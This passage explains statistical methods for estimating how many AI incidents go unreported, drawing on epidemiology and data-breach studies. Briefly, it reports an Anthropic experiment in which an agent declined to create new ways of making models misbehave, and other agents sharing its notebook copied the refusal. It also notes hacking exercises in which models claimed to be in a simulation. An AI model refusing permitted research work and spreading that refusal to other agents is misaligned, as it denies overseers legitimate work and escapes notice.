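One-way error is the least important of these. The incident databases have it only approximately, because they include unproven allegations, and disease registries have it too. *Estimating the class prior for positive and unlabelled data via logistic regression* (Łazęcka, Mielniczuk and Teisseyre, 2021) treats positive-unlabelled data as a special case of noisy labels. The general case has two error rates, one for positives recorded as negative and one for negatives recorded as positive. In the positive-unlabelled case, the second rate is zero.

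If the rate of missed positives can vary with the features x, it equals 1 − e(x), and one-sided noise and positive-unlabelled data become algebraically equivalent. An analyst who knows e(x) can use either set of formulas and get the same answer. A sceptic could therefore argue that the distinction is only a matter of vocabulary.

But the analyst still has to estimate e(x). A laboratory can measure how often a test misses a disease by running it on samples of known status, and can expect roughly the same rate next month. Corporate disclosure has no such samples, and the rate at which companies fail to report incidents may change as soon as a regulator starts acting on it. The other four differences affect how an analyst can estimate e(x) and how far to trust the estimate.

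### What the reports determine

For deployments of any one kind, the report rate is the share that had both an incident and a report, plus the share that had a report but no incident. The second share is zero if every report describes a real incident, which leaves the identity given earlier:

P(S = 1 | x) = e(x) × P(Y = 1 | x)

The data determine only the product of e(x) and P(Y = 1 | x). Doubling e(x) and halving P(Y = 1 | x) leaves the expected reports unchanged, as does multiplying and dividing by any other factor that keeps both probabilities at or below 1. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that if any case can have any propensity, nobody can know whether a case is unlabelled because positives like it rarely get labels or because it was unlikely to be positive.

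The table compares two worlds that produce identical reports. World A is the example register. In World B every incident has the same 19% chance of a report, but public-facing deployments have far more incidents. (The World B counts are rounded.)

| | A: public-facing | A: internal | B: public-facing | B: internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Had an incident | 400 | 600 | 842 | 158 |
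| Share of incidents reported | 40% | 5% | 19% | 19% |
| **Reported** | **160** | **30** | **160** | **30** |
| Hidden positives | 240 | 570 | 682 | 128 |
| Hidden positives per 100 blank lines | 6.3 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 2.1 |

Both worlds have 1,000 deployments with an incident and a label frequency of 19%, so a regulator who knew the true total would still not know where to send inspectors. In World A, inspectors would find more hidden positives at internal deployments, while in World B they would find about eight times as many per visit at public-facing ones.

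World B satisfies the assumption that reports are selected completely at random, so the eight-to-one ratio of report rates is also the true ratio of risk. The total number of deployments with incidents is still unknown, because Łazęcka and colleagues prove that under this assumption the distribution of features and reports depends on prevalence and label frequency only through their product. For example, a label frequency of 38% and 500 deployments with incidents would produce the same 190 reports. The only constraint is that no group can have more positives than deployments. Label frequency must therefore be at least 4%, the report rate for public-facing deployments, so prevalence could be anywhere from 1.9% to 47.5%.

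An assumption about how incident probability varies with a system's features can make it possible to estimate the label frequency, c. Suppose the probability follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and rises with the number of users. For very large systems it approaches 1, so the analyst can read c from the level where the report rate flattens out. Łazęcka and colleagues prove that the solution is unique in this case if c is constant. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the parameters can also be identified when e(x) varies, provided that e(x) and the incident probability are both logistic with different parameters. These results don't help with the example register, whose single yes-or-no feature gives two report rates and no curve. Where they do apply, the estimate depends on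 the assumed curve being right.

### Unsettled cases and shared models

A negative can be mislabelled only if there is a right answer, and some AI incidents don't have one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about the cause of an incident and the extent and severity of the harm.

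In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the events were known but their cause was unsettled. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the model's own goals or values), partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased. An analyst compiling a register of alignment failures might have omitted the events in August and included them in October.

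In one of Anthropic's internal experiments, an agent declined to invent new ways of making models misbehave, and later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The usual metrics looked normal, and people noticed only three days later. Anthropic corrected the behaviour but neither condemned nor endorsed the refusal. Even an inspector with complete access to the logs could not say whether this was an incident, because that depends on how "incident" is defined.

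Medicine has borderline cases too, such as blood pressure near the cut-off for hypertension, so this is a difference of degree. An analyst can account for borderline cases by estimating prevalence under both a strict and a broad definition. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on the definition.

Like infections, which spread between people, AI incidents occur in clusters, because one faulty model may serve thousands of organisations. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced the "variant", a short entry for a repeat of a known incident, and suggested using it for models that produce thousands of unreported incidents.

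Slow disclosure can leave incidents missing from a register. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the file-transfer company MOVEit that exposed data from 30 companies on the New York Stock Exchange at the same time. The earliest disclosures came four to five months later, and the largest group of companies took more than a year. A register closed three months after the attack would have had 30 hidden positives and no reports.

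Clustered incidents make estimates less certain than they look. Suppose that the 1,000 incidents in the example register came from 20 faulty models, each used by 50 deployments, and that exposing a fault reveals all 50 incidents at once. If each fault has a 19% chance of exposure, the expected number of reports is still 190. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is about 88. If each incident came to light independently, it would be about 12. An analyst who assumed independence would be far too confident. (An inspector, on the other hand, benefits from clustering, because one report about a shared model is a good reason to check the other deployments that use it.)

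### Silence and scrutiny: evidence from data breaches

Unlike a laboratory that misses a case, a company may gain a good deal by hiding an incident. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied this in 2018 with data on 276 cyber-attacks on US listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that companies probably stay silent because they fear the lawsuits that follow disclosure almost automatically. Companies usually justify their silence by calling the attack immaterial.

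One study of attacks on companies classified an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. The study counted 47 withheld attacks, 143 that the companies disclosed and 86 that the companies treated as immaterial. In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 3.6% for withheld attacks and 0.7% for disclosed ones, adjusted for market movements.

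From these figures they estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. The calculation has three steps:

1. Silence has a price. Investors who suspect a hidden attack mark the shares down by the probability of one times the average damage that hidden attacks do. A manager discloses if the damage from the actual attack is smaller than this markdown, so there is a tipping point at which the two are equal.
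2. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the tipping point, the tipping point is twice the average: 2 × 0.72% = 1.44%.
3. Dividing 1.44% by the average damage from withheld attacks, 3.56%, gives a probability of about 40%.

Without the assumption of an even spread, the probability could be as low as 20%. With or without it, the probability describes what investors believe at the tipping point, not the share of attacks that companies disclose, so an analyst can't use it as a label frequency.

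The difference in share prices is only tentative evidence that companies hide their worst attacks. Part of the larger fall after withheld attacks may be a penalty for the concealment itself. On a severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3, a small difference that was only weakly significant. The sample also includes only the withheld attacks that an outsider eventually found, and severe attacks may be easier to find.

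There is some evidence that companies respond to scrutiny. Those incorporated in states with stricter disclosure laws withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. In a second study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on their knowledge of withheld attacks, but were less likely to trade before disclosure where state law clearly required a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes European aviation's reporting rules as a model for AI because they combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. If companies respond to such rules, an estimate of label frequency made under one law may not hold under another.

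Brau and colleagues looked for breaches that companies never disclosed. Thieves often advertise stolen data on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to reach. The researchers counted weekly offers to sell data from companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2020 and early 2025. They inferred a "shadow breach" when offers were more than three standard deviations above the company's average in at least three of four consecutive weeks, with no disclosed breach within a year. They identified 245 shadow breaches this way, compared with 215 disclosed ones. Offers were also about 36% above normal in the 24 weeks before a disclosed breach, which supports the idea that a surge in offers can indicate a real breach.

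The two totals are not directly comparable because only 81 of the 215 disclosed breaches had enough dark-web activity to meet the same rule. If the rule detects undisclosed breaches at the same rate and raises no false alarms, the 245 cases that met it imply about 650 undisclosed breaches, or three for every disclosed one.

But some of the 245 surges are probably false alarms. Sellers sometimes advertise old or non-existent data, and data stolen from a supplier could make its client look breached. The study has no independent confirmation that the surges were breaches. Two of its authors work for Cyber Intelligence House, which collected the dark-web data and sells such data.

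A company may not have disclosed a real shadow breach because it never noticed the breach or judged it immaterial, so the missing disclosure doesn't prove that anyone chose to stay silent. Companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring the dark web or similar security practices had a 42% predicted probability of disclosure, compared with 14% for the others. This suggests that many of these breaches went unreported because companies didn't detect them, although companies that monitor more may also be more open in general.

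The study also complicates the earlier finding about severity. For the 81 disclosed breaches that met the rule, share prices fell by 5.3% in the five weeks after the surge in offers began. They fell by only 0.8% after the official disclosure, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors seem to have reacted months before the announcement, so a small fall on disclosure doesn't prove that the breach was mild. Share prices fell by 3.5% after shadow breaches, so by this measure the undisclosed breaches were no worse than the disclosed ones.

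### Mild and severe incidents

Severity may also make an incident more likely to appear in one register and less likely to appear in another. In medicine, people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, and *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* uses symptom severity as an example of labelling bias. A severe AI incident is likewise easier to detect, more likely to meet a legal threshold and more attractive to journalists, but the organisation responsible has more to lose by disclosing it. A register built from press reports might therefore over-represent severe incidents, while one built from voluntary disclosures might over-represent mild ones.

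Suppose that reluctance to disclose dominates at the public-facing deployments in the example register. Of their 400 incidents, 200 are mild and 200 severe.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Share reported | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Reported | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Hidden positives | 80 | 160 | 240 |

Three quarters of the reports describe mild incidents, although only half of the incidents were mild. Two thirds of the hidden positives are severe.

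Severity is a feature of the incident, not the deployment. For a blank record, the analyst doesn't know whether there was an incident, let alone how severe it was, and so can't correct each severity group separately. When the chance of a label depends on variables missing from the data, the selected-at-random assumption fails, as *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out, and reports are selected not at random.

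An analyst who knew the overall reporting rate, 40% across mild and severe incidents, could divide 160 by 0.40 and get the correct count of 400. But the estimated cost would be too low. Suppose a mild incident costs the insurer $10,000 and a severe one $90,000, which keeps the true average at the earlier figure of $50,000. The average among reported incidents is only $30,000, so multiplying it by the correct count gives $12 million, when the true cost is $20 million.

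The average reporting rate also changes with the mix of incidents. If the following year has 300 mild incidents and 100 severe ones, and the two reporting rates stay the same, there will be 200 reports instead of 160. The number of incidents will still be 400, and their total cost will have fallen from $20 million to $12 million. But an analyst who still uses 40% will estimate 500 incidents and conclude that the problem has grown by a quarter.

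## Estimating how many incidents went unreported

A regulator that knew the label frequency, c, was 0.19 could divide its 190 reports by 0.19 to get 1,000 incidents. (This section assumes each deployment has at most one incident, so the number of incidents equals the number of deployments with one.) Epidemiologists need to do the same calculation but seldom know the label frequency. They measure it step by step where surveys allow, infer it from the overlap between incomplete lists, or repeat the calculation for a range of plausible values. Late reports need a separate correction.

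### Multipliers

*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011) estimates how many people fall ill each year from 31 known pathogens. An illness enters the laboratory-based count only if the patient seeks care and gives a sample, the laboratory tests for the right organism and finds it, and the result reaches the health authorities. The *multiplier* is the number of illnesses that each recorded case represents, and it equals one divided by the share of illnesses that pass every step.

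The first two shares came from surveys of the general population. Of people with bloody diarrhoea, 35% sought care, and 36% of those gave a stool sample. For milder diarrhoea, the shares were 18% and 19%. Each sample from a bloody case therefore represents about 8 such cases, and each sample from a milder case about 29, before allowing for infections that the laboratory misses.

Laboratories confirm about 41,930 salmonella cases a year. Multiplying by the full multiplier for salmonella, 29.3, gives 1.23 million illnesses. People caught 11% of these abroad, and 94% of the rest came from food, which leaves about 1,028,000. The published figure is 1,027,561, an average over 100,000 simulations in which the inputs varied. Its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true number with 90% probability if the model is right, runs from 645,000 to 1.68 million.

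Even within one country and one group of diseases, the multipliers for underdiagnosis range from 1.1 to 142.7. The lowest is for a form of tuberculosis for which Scallan and colleagues assumed that every patient seeks care. They had no multiplier for *Clostridium perfringens*, a common cause of food poisoning, so they used the one for salmonella, 29.3. Recorded outbreaks of *C. perfringens* included 1,295 illnesses a year. They multiplied this by 25.5 to account for illnesses outside recorded outbreaks, and then by 29.3, which gave an estimate of 966,000 illnesses a year, or about 750 for each one on record.

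Multipliers also go out of date. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) updated *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* under the same title, raising the multiplier for campylobacter from 30.3 to 52.8 and the one for salmonella from 29.3 to about 39. For one group of *E. coli*, the multiplier fell from 106.8 to 42.7. New laboratory tests, surveys and methods all contributed. Applying the old campylobacter multiplier to the new case count would have given a total 43% too low. The estimate for *C. perfringens* still relied on the salmonella multiplier, and its interval now ran from 19,300 to 3.1 million illnesses.

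Gibbons and colleagues advise against borrowing multipliers, particularly from another country or disease group. The published values they collected for salmonella infections range from 0.4 to 2,083. For campylobacter, they give a maximum of 39,000, for Bulgaria, although their table lists 47,191 for Greece. The extremes come from studies that infer a country's infection rate from illness in returning tourists. But even within the United Kingdom, estimates for salmonella range from 3.2 to 40, depending on the method. The highest British and Dutch figures come from studies that multiply together a factor for every step of the chain, which may count some missed cases twice.

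*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with the reactions found by intensive monitoring. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, a figure often repeated in drug safety. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites it as "as high as 94%", but the share was about 98% or more in a quarter of the studies. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which means multiplying the number of reports by between about 6 and 50 to estimate the total number of reactions.

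Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five of the general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions. The later review gives two very different reporting rates for dangerous skin reactions. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis over six years, while one Australian centre reported 71.6% of its 81 severe cases. These rates imply multipliers of 25 and 1.4.

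If the regulator in the example borrowed the 40% reporting rate that Meurs and colleagues found for ransomware, it would estimate 475 incidents from its 190 reports. With the 6% rate implied by the drug-safety median, it would estimate 3,167. Both rates may be right for their own fields, but neither fits the register, where the true total is 1,000.

AI incidents also lack the surveys that the foodborne estimates depend on. People know when they have had diarrhoea, so a survey can ask what they did about it. A survey of staff could show how many of the incidents they noticed were reported to a regulator, but not how many incidents nobody noticed. The analyst would have to guess the share that were noticed, and errors at several steps multiply. In the earlier chain of six filters, a pass rate of 61% at each filter gave a reporting rate of about 5% and a multiplier of 19. If the true pass rate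 at each filter were 55%, the multiplier would be 36.

### Two lists and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the total without measuring the chain. Ecologists devised it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. The same method can be applied to incidents by using lists of incidents in place of catches.

Let N be the unknown number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ the numbers on two lists, and m the number on both. If the second list is equally likely to include an incident whether or not the first one does, the share of the first list that also appears on the second should be close to the second list's share of all incidents:

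m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

This formula has no finite answer when m is zero and tends to be too high when m is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose the regulator obtains a second list, perhaps from an insurer, that includes 30% of the public-facing incidents and 10% of the internal ones. Within each group, an incident's chance of being on the second list doesn't depend on whether it is on the first.

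| | Public-facing | Internal | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register (n₁) | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| On the second list (n₂) | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| On both (m) | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Estimate, n₁n₂ / m | 400 | 600 | 671 |
| Estimate with Chapman's correction | 397 | 472 | 664 |
| True number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The separate estimates are right, but the pooled one is a third too low. Public-facing incidents are more likely to be on either list, so they account for most of the overlap. If the lists were independent across all 1,000 incidents, the expected overlap would be about 34 incidents. The actual overlap is 51, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, therefore assumes independence only among cases with the same recorded features, such as location. This helps only if the recorded features are the ones that influence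 reporting. If severity influences reporting and neither list records it, the analyst can't group incidents by severity.

#### An overlap of three

The internal estimate of 600 is exactly right only because the example uses expected values. In practice the overlap varies by chance. The usual variance for Chapman's estimate is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

For the internal incidents, this gives a standard error of 191 and a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 850 around the estimate of 472. The lower limit is only slightly above the 87 distinct incidents already on the two lists. For the public-facing incidents, the interval is about 326 to 468.

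A single matching mistake also changes the estimate substantially, because only three internal incidents are shared, and more computation can't make up for so few. If the analyst misses one of the three matches, m falls to 2 and the estimate rises from 472 to 629. One false match would instead raise m to 4 and lower the estimate from 472 to 377.

*Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* describes the same weakness in a study with three sources. Few patients appeared in more than one source, so the estimate had a large standard error and a wide interval.

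#### Conditions

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared hospital records with reports to a drug-safety database, gives the conditions for a two-list estimate. The table adds how AI incident lists could violate each condition and how that would change the estimate.

| Condition | How AI lists could break it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry is a real case under the same definition | One list includes hazards or false allegations | Too high |
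| Both lists cover the same closed population, place and period | The lists date the same incident to different years | Too high |
| The analyst finds every shared case | One list omits the company's name | Too high |
| Every case is equally likely to be on a list | Both lists favour severe incidents | Too low |
| The lists are independent | One list copies from the other | Too low |

Researchers don't always check these conditions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture-recapture studies that used the French hospital database, eight of which compared it with only one other source. The review records no check of the assumptions for the studies of hantavirus and of deaths from mucormycosis, a fungal infection. (The hospital database contained an estimated 37% of hantavirus cases but 73% of invasive meningococcal infections,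 so even one database has no single coverage rate.)

The estimate leaves out any incident that has no chance of appearing on either list. Gibbons and colleagues point out that comparing medical lists, for example, doesn't account for people who never seek care. Suppose nobody noticed 200 of the 600 internal incidents. Lists of 30 and 60 drawn independently from the other 400 would share 4.5 incidents on average, and from that overlap the formula would correctly give 400 noticed incidents, but the analyst would have no sign that another 200 had occurred.

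### Three or more lists

With a third list, the analyst can allow for some dependence between lists. Each incident then has one of eight histories, from being on all three lists to being on none, and the analyst can count the incidents with every history except the last. Here n₁₁₁ is the number on all three lists, n₁₀₀ is the number on the first list only, and so on. A *log-linear model* expresses the logarithm of each expected count as the sum of an overall level, one term for each list, one for each pair of lists and one for all three together. The model has eight terms but there are only seven counts, so one term must be left out. Analysts usually set the term for all three lists to zero, a choice that *drpop* traces to Fienberg in 1972.

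The meaning of this choice depends on the *odds ratio* between two lists, which is the number of incidents on both times the number on neither, divided by the product of the numbers on only one. A value of 1 means that the lists are independent, and a higher value means that they tend to include the same incidents. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that with two lists, dropping the highest term amounts to assuming independence. With three, the first two lists may be dependent, but the odds ratio between them must be the same for incidents on the third list as for incidents not on it. Solving for the unseen count gives

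n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁ n₁₀₀ n₀₁₀ n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀ n₁₀₁ n₀₁₁)

Suppose the regulator adds a confidential staff survey that finds a quarter of the public-facing incidents and a third of the internal ones, again independently within each group. Pooling the groups gives 13 incidents on all three lists, 38, 37 and 37 on exactly two, and 102, 92 and 213 on exactly one. The formula gives an estimate of 500 incidents on no list and 1,032 in total, compared with true values of 468 and 1,000. The pooled estimate of the total from two lists was 671. The three-list estimate is closer because the terms for pairs of lists account for most of the dependence created by pooling the groups.

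#### An assumption the data cannot test

The analyst could set the highest term to a nonzero value and fit the seven counts equally well. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that fixing this term places no restriction on the observed data. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the term is zero, even though the estimate of unreported incidents depends on that assumption.

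For instance, pooling the groups in the two-list example leaves 139 incidents on the register alone, 129 on the second list alone and 51 on both. If the odds ratio is θ, the number on neither list is θ × 139 × 129 / 51, or about 352θ. With the same three observed counts, independence (θ = 1) gives a total of 671, and an odds ratio of 1.94 gives the true total of 1,000.

One response is to assume only that the dependence between the lists lies within certain limits. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) derives the resulting range of population sizes, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* proposes a similar sensitivity analysis. If the odds ratio in the example lies between one half and 2, the total lies between 495 and 1,022. This range does not allow for chance, and it only just includes the true figure. The limits have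 to come from knowledge of how the lists were compiled.

#### Referrals

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, examine the effect of one source passing cases directly to another, as when a clinic refers a drug user to a treatment service. They call such people "precaptured", because their second appearance is not an independent recapture. They show that referrals will often violate the assumption about the highest term and can seriously bias the result.

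For the 400 public-facing incidents, the formula's total is too low if the third list also copies from the other two. If it adds half of the first list's incidents that it had missed, and then half of the second list's incidents that it still lacks, the three lists together contain 274 different incidents. The formula estimates that 66 more are on no list, when the true number is 126, so the total comes to 340 instead of 400. Using only the first two lists would have given the correct total.

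### Applying this to the AI incident databases

The three public AI incident databases share their sources, which makes them less suited to capture-recapture than they appear. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC mainly to news and trade media, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does the same for the Monitor's events. All three databases are therefore likely to include widely covered failures and to miss those that no journalist hears about.

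Some incidents probably also reached one database by referral from another. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger and colleagues, matched some records by a shared AI Incident Database number, and whoever added that number to another database's record had presumably seen the original entry.

The published totals are 2,872 incidents in the two curated databases together and 6,129 in the OECD monitor alone. A two-list estimate also needs the number of curated incidents that the OECD monitor contains, which can't be calculated from these totals. It should be possible to count them using the released incident-level data. The table shows how much the estimate changes across three invented values for this overlap.

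| Curated incidents also in the OECD monitor | Total if the lists are independent | Total if the odds ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38,000 | 154,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,500 | 66,000 |
| 2,000 | 11,700 | 22,400 |

Shared news sources make the odds ratio greater than 1, so the middle column would be too low whatever the true overlap is. The merging rules have the opposite effect: keeping doubtful records apart leaves some shared incidents unmatched, which reduces the observed overlap and raises the estimate. Nobody has measured either error, so we can't assume they cancel. Even the right-hand column would cover only incidents that had some chance of reaching the news.

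A list compiled from sources other than news would be more useful than a fourth news database. The dark-web study by Brau and colleagues used such a list for data breaches. The earlier figure of 650 undisclosed breaches is in effect a two-list estimate that compares disclosures with surges in offers of stolen data. It is too low if large breaches are more likely both to be disclosed and to cause a surge. For AI, insurance claims or confidential staff reports might serve as the second list.

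### Reports that have not arrived yet

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years, so annual counts change after publication. The count for the most recent period is always lower than it will be later.

To correct for this, an analyst uses older incidents to estimate what share of reports arrives within a given time, then divides each recent count by the share that should have arrived by now. Suppose the register's 190 reports arrive as follows.

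| Quarter of the incident | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that will eventually arrive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 190 |
| Share that arrives by 31 December | 80% | 70% | 60% | 25% | |
| Reports on the register at 31 December | 40 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 115 |

The raw counts suggest that incidents fell by three quarters during the year. Dividing each count by the share of incidents reported gives estimates of 50, 50, 50 and 40. The last estimate is sensitive to small changes because it multiplies 10 reports by four, so two more or two fewer reports would change it by eight.

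An analyst has to estimate the delays from incidents old enough for late reports to have arrived. Among incidents that began within the past year, every known delay is shorter than a year, so using only those would make reports seem to arrive quickly. For AI incidents the delay can exceed a year, as the gaps between harm and listed date in *Whose Risks Count?* showed, and editors may have added the entries even later than the listed date.

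The correction also fails when delays change. Suppose a new law with a short deadline doubled the share of fourth-quarter reports that arrive by December, from 25% to 50%. The register would then show 20 of the eventual 40 reports. An analyst still using the old share would estimate 80, and might mistake faster reporting for a surge in incidents. Even a perfect correction recovers only the 190 reports that eventually arrive. Estimating the 810 incidents that are never reported requires one of the other methods.

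### Working through a range of reporting rates

When there is no survey and no independent second list, the analyst can still calculate the total under each plausible reporting rate. Epidemiologists call this *quantitative bias analysis*. For the example register, with the earlier cost of $50,000 per incident, it looks like this:

| Assumed label frequency, c | Incidents | Prevalence | Total cost |
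|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,800 | 38% | $190 million |
| 10% | 1,900 | 19% | $95 million |
| 19% (true value) | 1,000 | 10% | $50 million |
| 30% | 633 | 6.3% | $32 million |
| 40% | 475 | 4.8% | $24 million |

The estimate is most sensitive to c when c is low. Raising c from 5% to 10% lowers the estimate by 1,900 incidents, while raising c from 30% to 40% lowers it by 158.

A probabilistic version gives each uncertain input a distribution instead of a list of values. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* did this for every step between infection and the official count, multiplied the distributions and took the inverse. It made separate estimates for three periods because the rules on who could get a test had changed. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly make separate estimates for the periods before and after a reporting law takes effect.

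If every value of c between 5% and 40% is equally likely, the median estimate for the example register is 844 incidents, the mean is 1,129, and 90% of the estimates lie between 497 and 2,815. The mean is higher than the median because low reporting rates produce very large totals. These figures depend on the assumed distribution, and collecting more reports of the same kind would barely narrow the interval.

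Nobody seems to have estimated the number of AI incidents worldwide. Mengesha and colleagues come closest in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which gives a procedure for estimating one kind of harm at a time. They use an authoritative source, such as crash filings, if one exists. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. They give no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Each estimate has an uncertainty factor u, and there should be a 95% probability that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u.

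The study of chatbots and self-harm treats the incident databases as a lower bound. Two matching entries for 2024 represent two conversations, while the 12 entries for 2025 represent at least 10,014. The number of entries rose sixfold, but the minimum number of conversations rose about five-thousandfold because of the composite entries described earlier. This lower bound depends so heavily on how one reads a few entries that it provides little information about the trend.

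Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are still easier to estimate than totals, since a constant reporting rate cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. The arithmetic is correct, but new reporting laws and growing press attention make it doubtful that the reporting rate for AI incidents is constant.

A regulator can sometimes make a decision even when its estimate has a wide range. Suppose it is confident that 40% of public-facing incidents are reported but unsure about the internal reporting rate. Unreported incidents then make up 6.25% of the blank public-facing lines. The share is higher among the blank internal lines only if fewer than about 7.4% of internal incidents are reported. If the public-facing reporting rate were 20%, that threshold would fall to 2.9%. To choose where to send its inspectors, the regulator needs to know only whether the internal rate is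 above or below the threshold, and even a small random audit might be enough to establish that.

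## Ranking deployments with positive and unlabelled data

An analyst can easily compare two kinds of deployment by hand, but a real list would also record the sector, the vendor, the underlying model, the number of users and perhaps dozens of other facts, and few deployments would match on all of them. To choose which ones to inspect, the analyst needs a classifier. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning tries to train one using only deployments with reported incidents and deployments with no report.

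### Dividing by the label frequency

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. They had a list of members and no list of non-members. If you ask a biologist for proteins that don't belong, the only answer is "all other proteins", and some of those do belong. Their method has three steps:

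1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones. Its score, g(x), estimates P(S = 1 | x), which for the register is the share of deployments with features x that have a report.
2. Average g(x) over some labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training, and use the average as the estimate of the label frequency, c.
3. Divide every score by that estimate to get P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of an incident.

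The division follows from the identity that the report rate is the incident rate times the reporting propensity. Under the SCAR assumption (selected completely at random), every incident has the same chance c of a report, so

g(x) = c × P(Y = 1 | x), and P(Y = 1 | x) = g(x) / c

The second step has a weaker justification. To show that g(x) equals c for a labelled case, the proof sets P(Y = 1 | x) to 1 because the case is positive. But P(Y = 1 | x) is the share of positives among all cases with the same features, and finding one positive among them doesn't make that share 1. The average therefore estimates c multiplied by the average of P(Y = 1 | x) over the labelled cases. This equals c only if the features alone make it certain that those cases are positive.

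The assumption that a positive case can be identified with certainty from its features can be nearly true. Elkan and Noto tested the method on 500 positive and 1,000 negative synthetic points, with a fifth of the positives labelled. They estimated that labelled share, c, at 0.1928 when the true value was 0.2, which is about what one would expect if a typical labelled point's position made it 96% certain to be positive. For AI deployments, no combination of sector and user numbers makes an incident that certain.

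In the example register, with deployment type as the only feature, g is the report rate for each type, 0.04 for public-facing deployments and 0.005 for internal ones. Averaging g over the 190 reports gives (160 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.005) / 190 = 0.034. The table shows the results for this value and two others.

| Value used for c | Public-facing | Internal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 (average score of reported cases) | 4,641 | 870 | 5,511 |
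| 0.04 (highest score) | 4,000 | 750 | 4,750 |
| 0.19 (true value) | 842 | 158 | 1,000 |
| **True number of incidents** | **400** | **600** | **1,000** |

The first row puts 4,641 incidents at 4,000 deployments, an impossible probability of 1.16. Elkan and Noto also suggest using the highest score as the estimate of c. This avoids impossible probabilities, but here it implies that every public-facing deployment had an incident. Unequal reporting doesn't cause these totals. If organisations of both kinds reported 19% of their incidents, g and the estimate of c would both be 0.019 everywhere, which would imply that all 10,000 deployments had an incident.

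An analyst who learned the true c elsewhere would get the right total but the wrong split. The 842 and 158 are the counts from World B, where reporting is equal but risk differs. Dividing every score by c does not change their order, so public-facing deployments rank first whatever its value.

Inspectors visit blank lines, and for those Elkan and Noto derive a separate formula:

P(Y = 1 | x, S = 0) = [(1 − c) / c] × [g(x) / (1 − g(x))]

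With c at 0.19, this again reproduces World B. It gives shares of 17.8% for blank public-facing lines and 2.1% for blank internal ones, but the true shares are 6.3% and 9.5%.

Ranking deployments by risk doesn't require SCAR. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* describes a weaker condition, the probabilistic gap assumption, under which a positive case is more likely to be labelled the less it resembles a negative one. Riskier deployments then have higher reporting rates, so g(x) ranks deployments correctly by risk. It may still misrank the blank lines by their chance of being unreported incidents. Suppose one kind of deployment has a 20% risk and reports 90% of its incidents, and another has a 10% risk and reports 10%. The first kind has the higher score, but only 2.4% of its blank lines are unreported incidents, compared with 9.1% for the second. It is also far from obvious that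 riskier organisations report a larger share of their incidents, since they have more to hide.

### One sample or two

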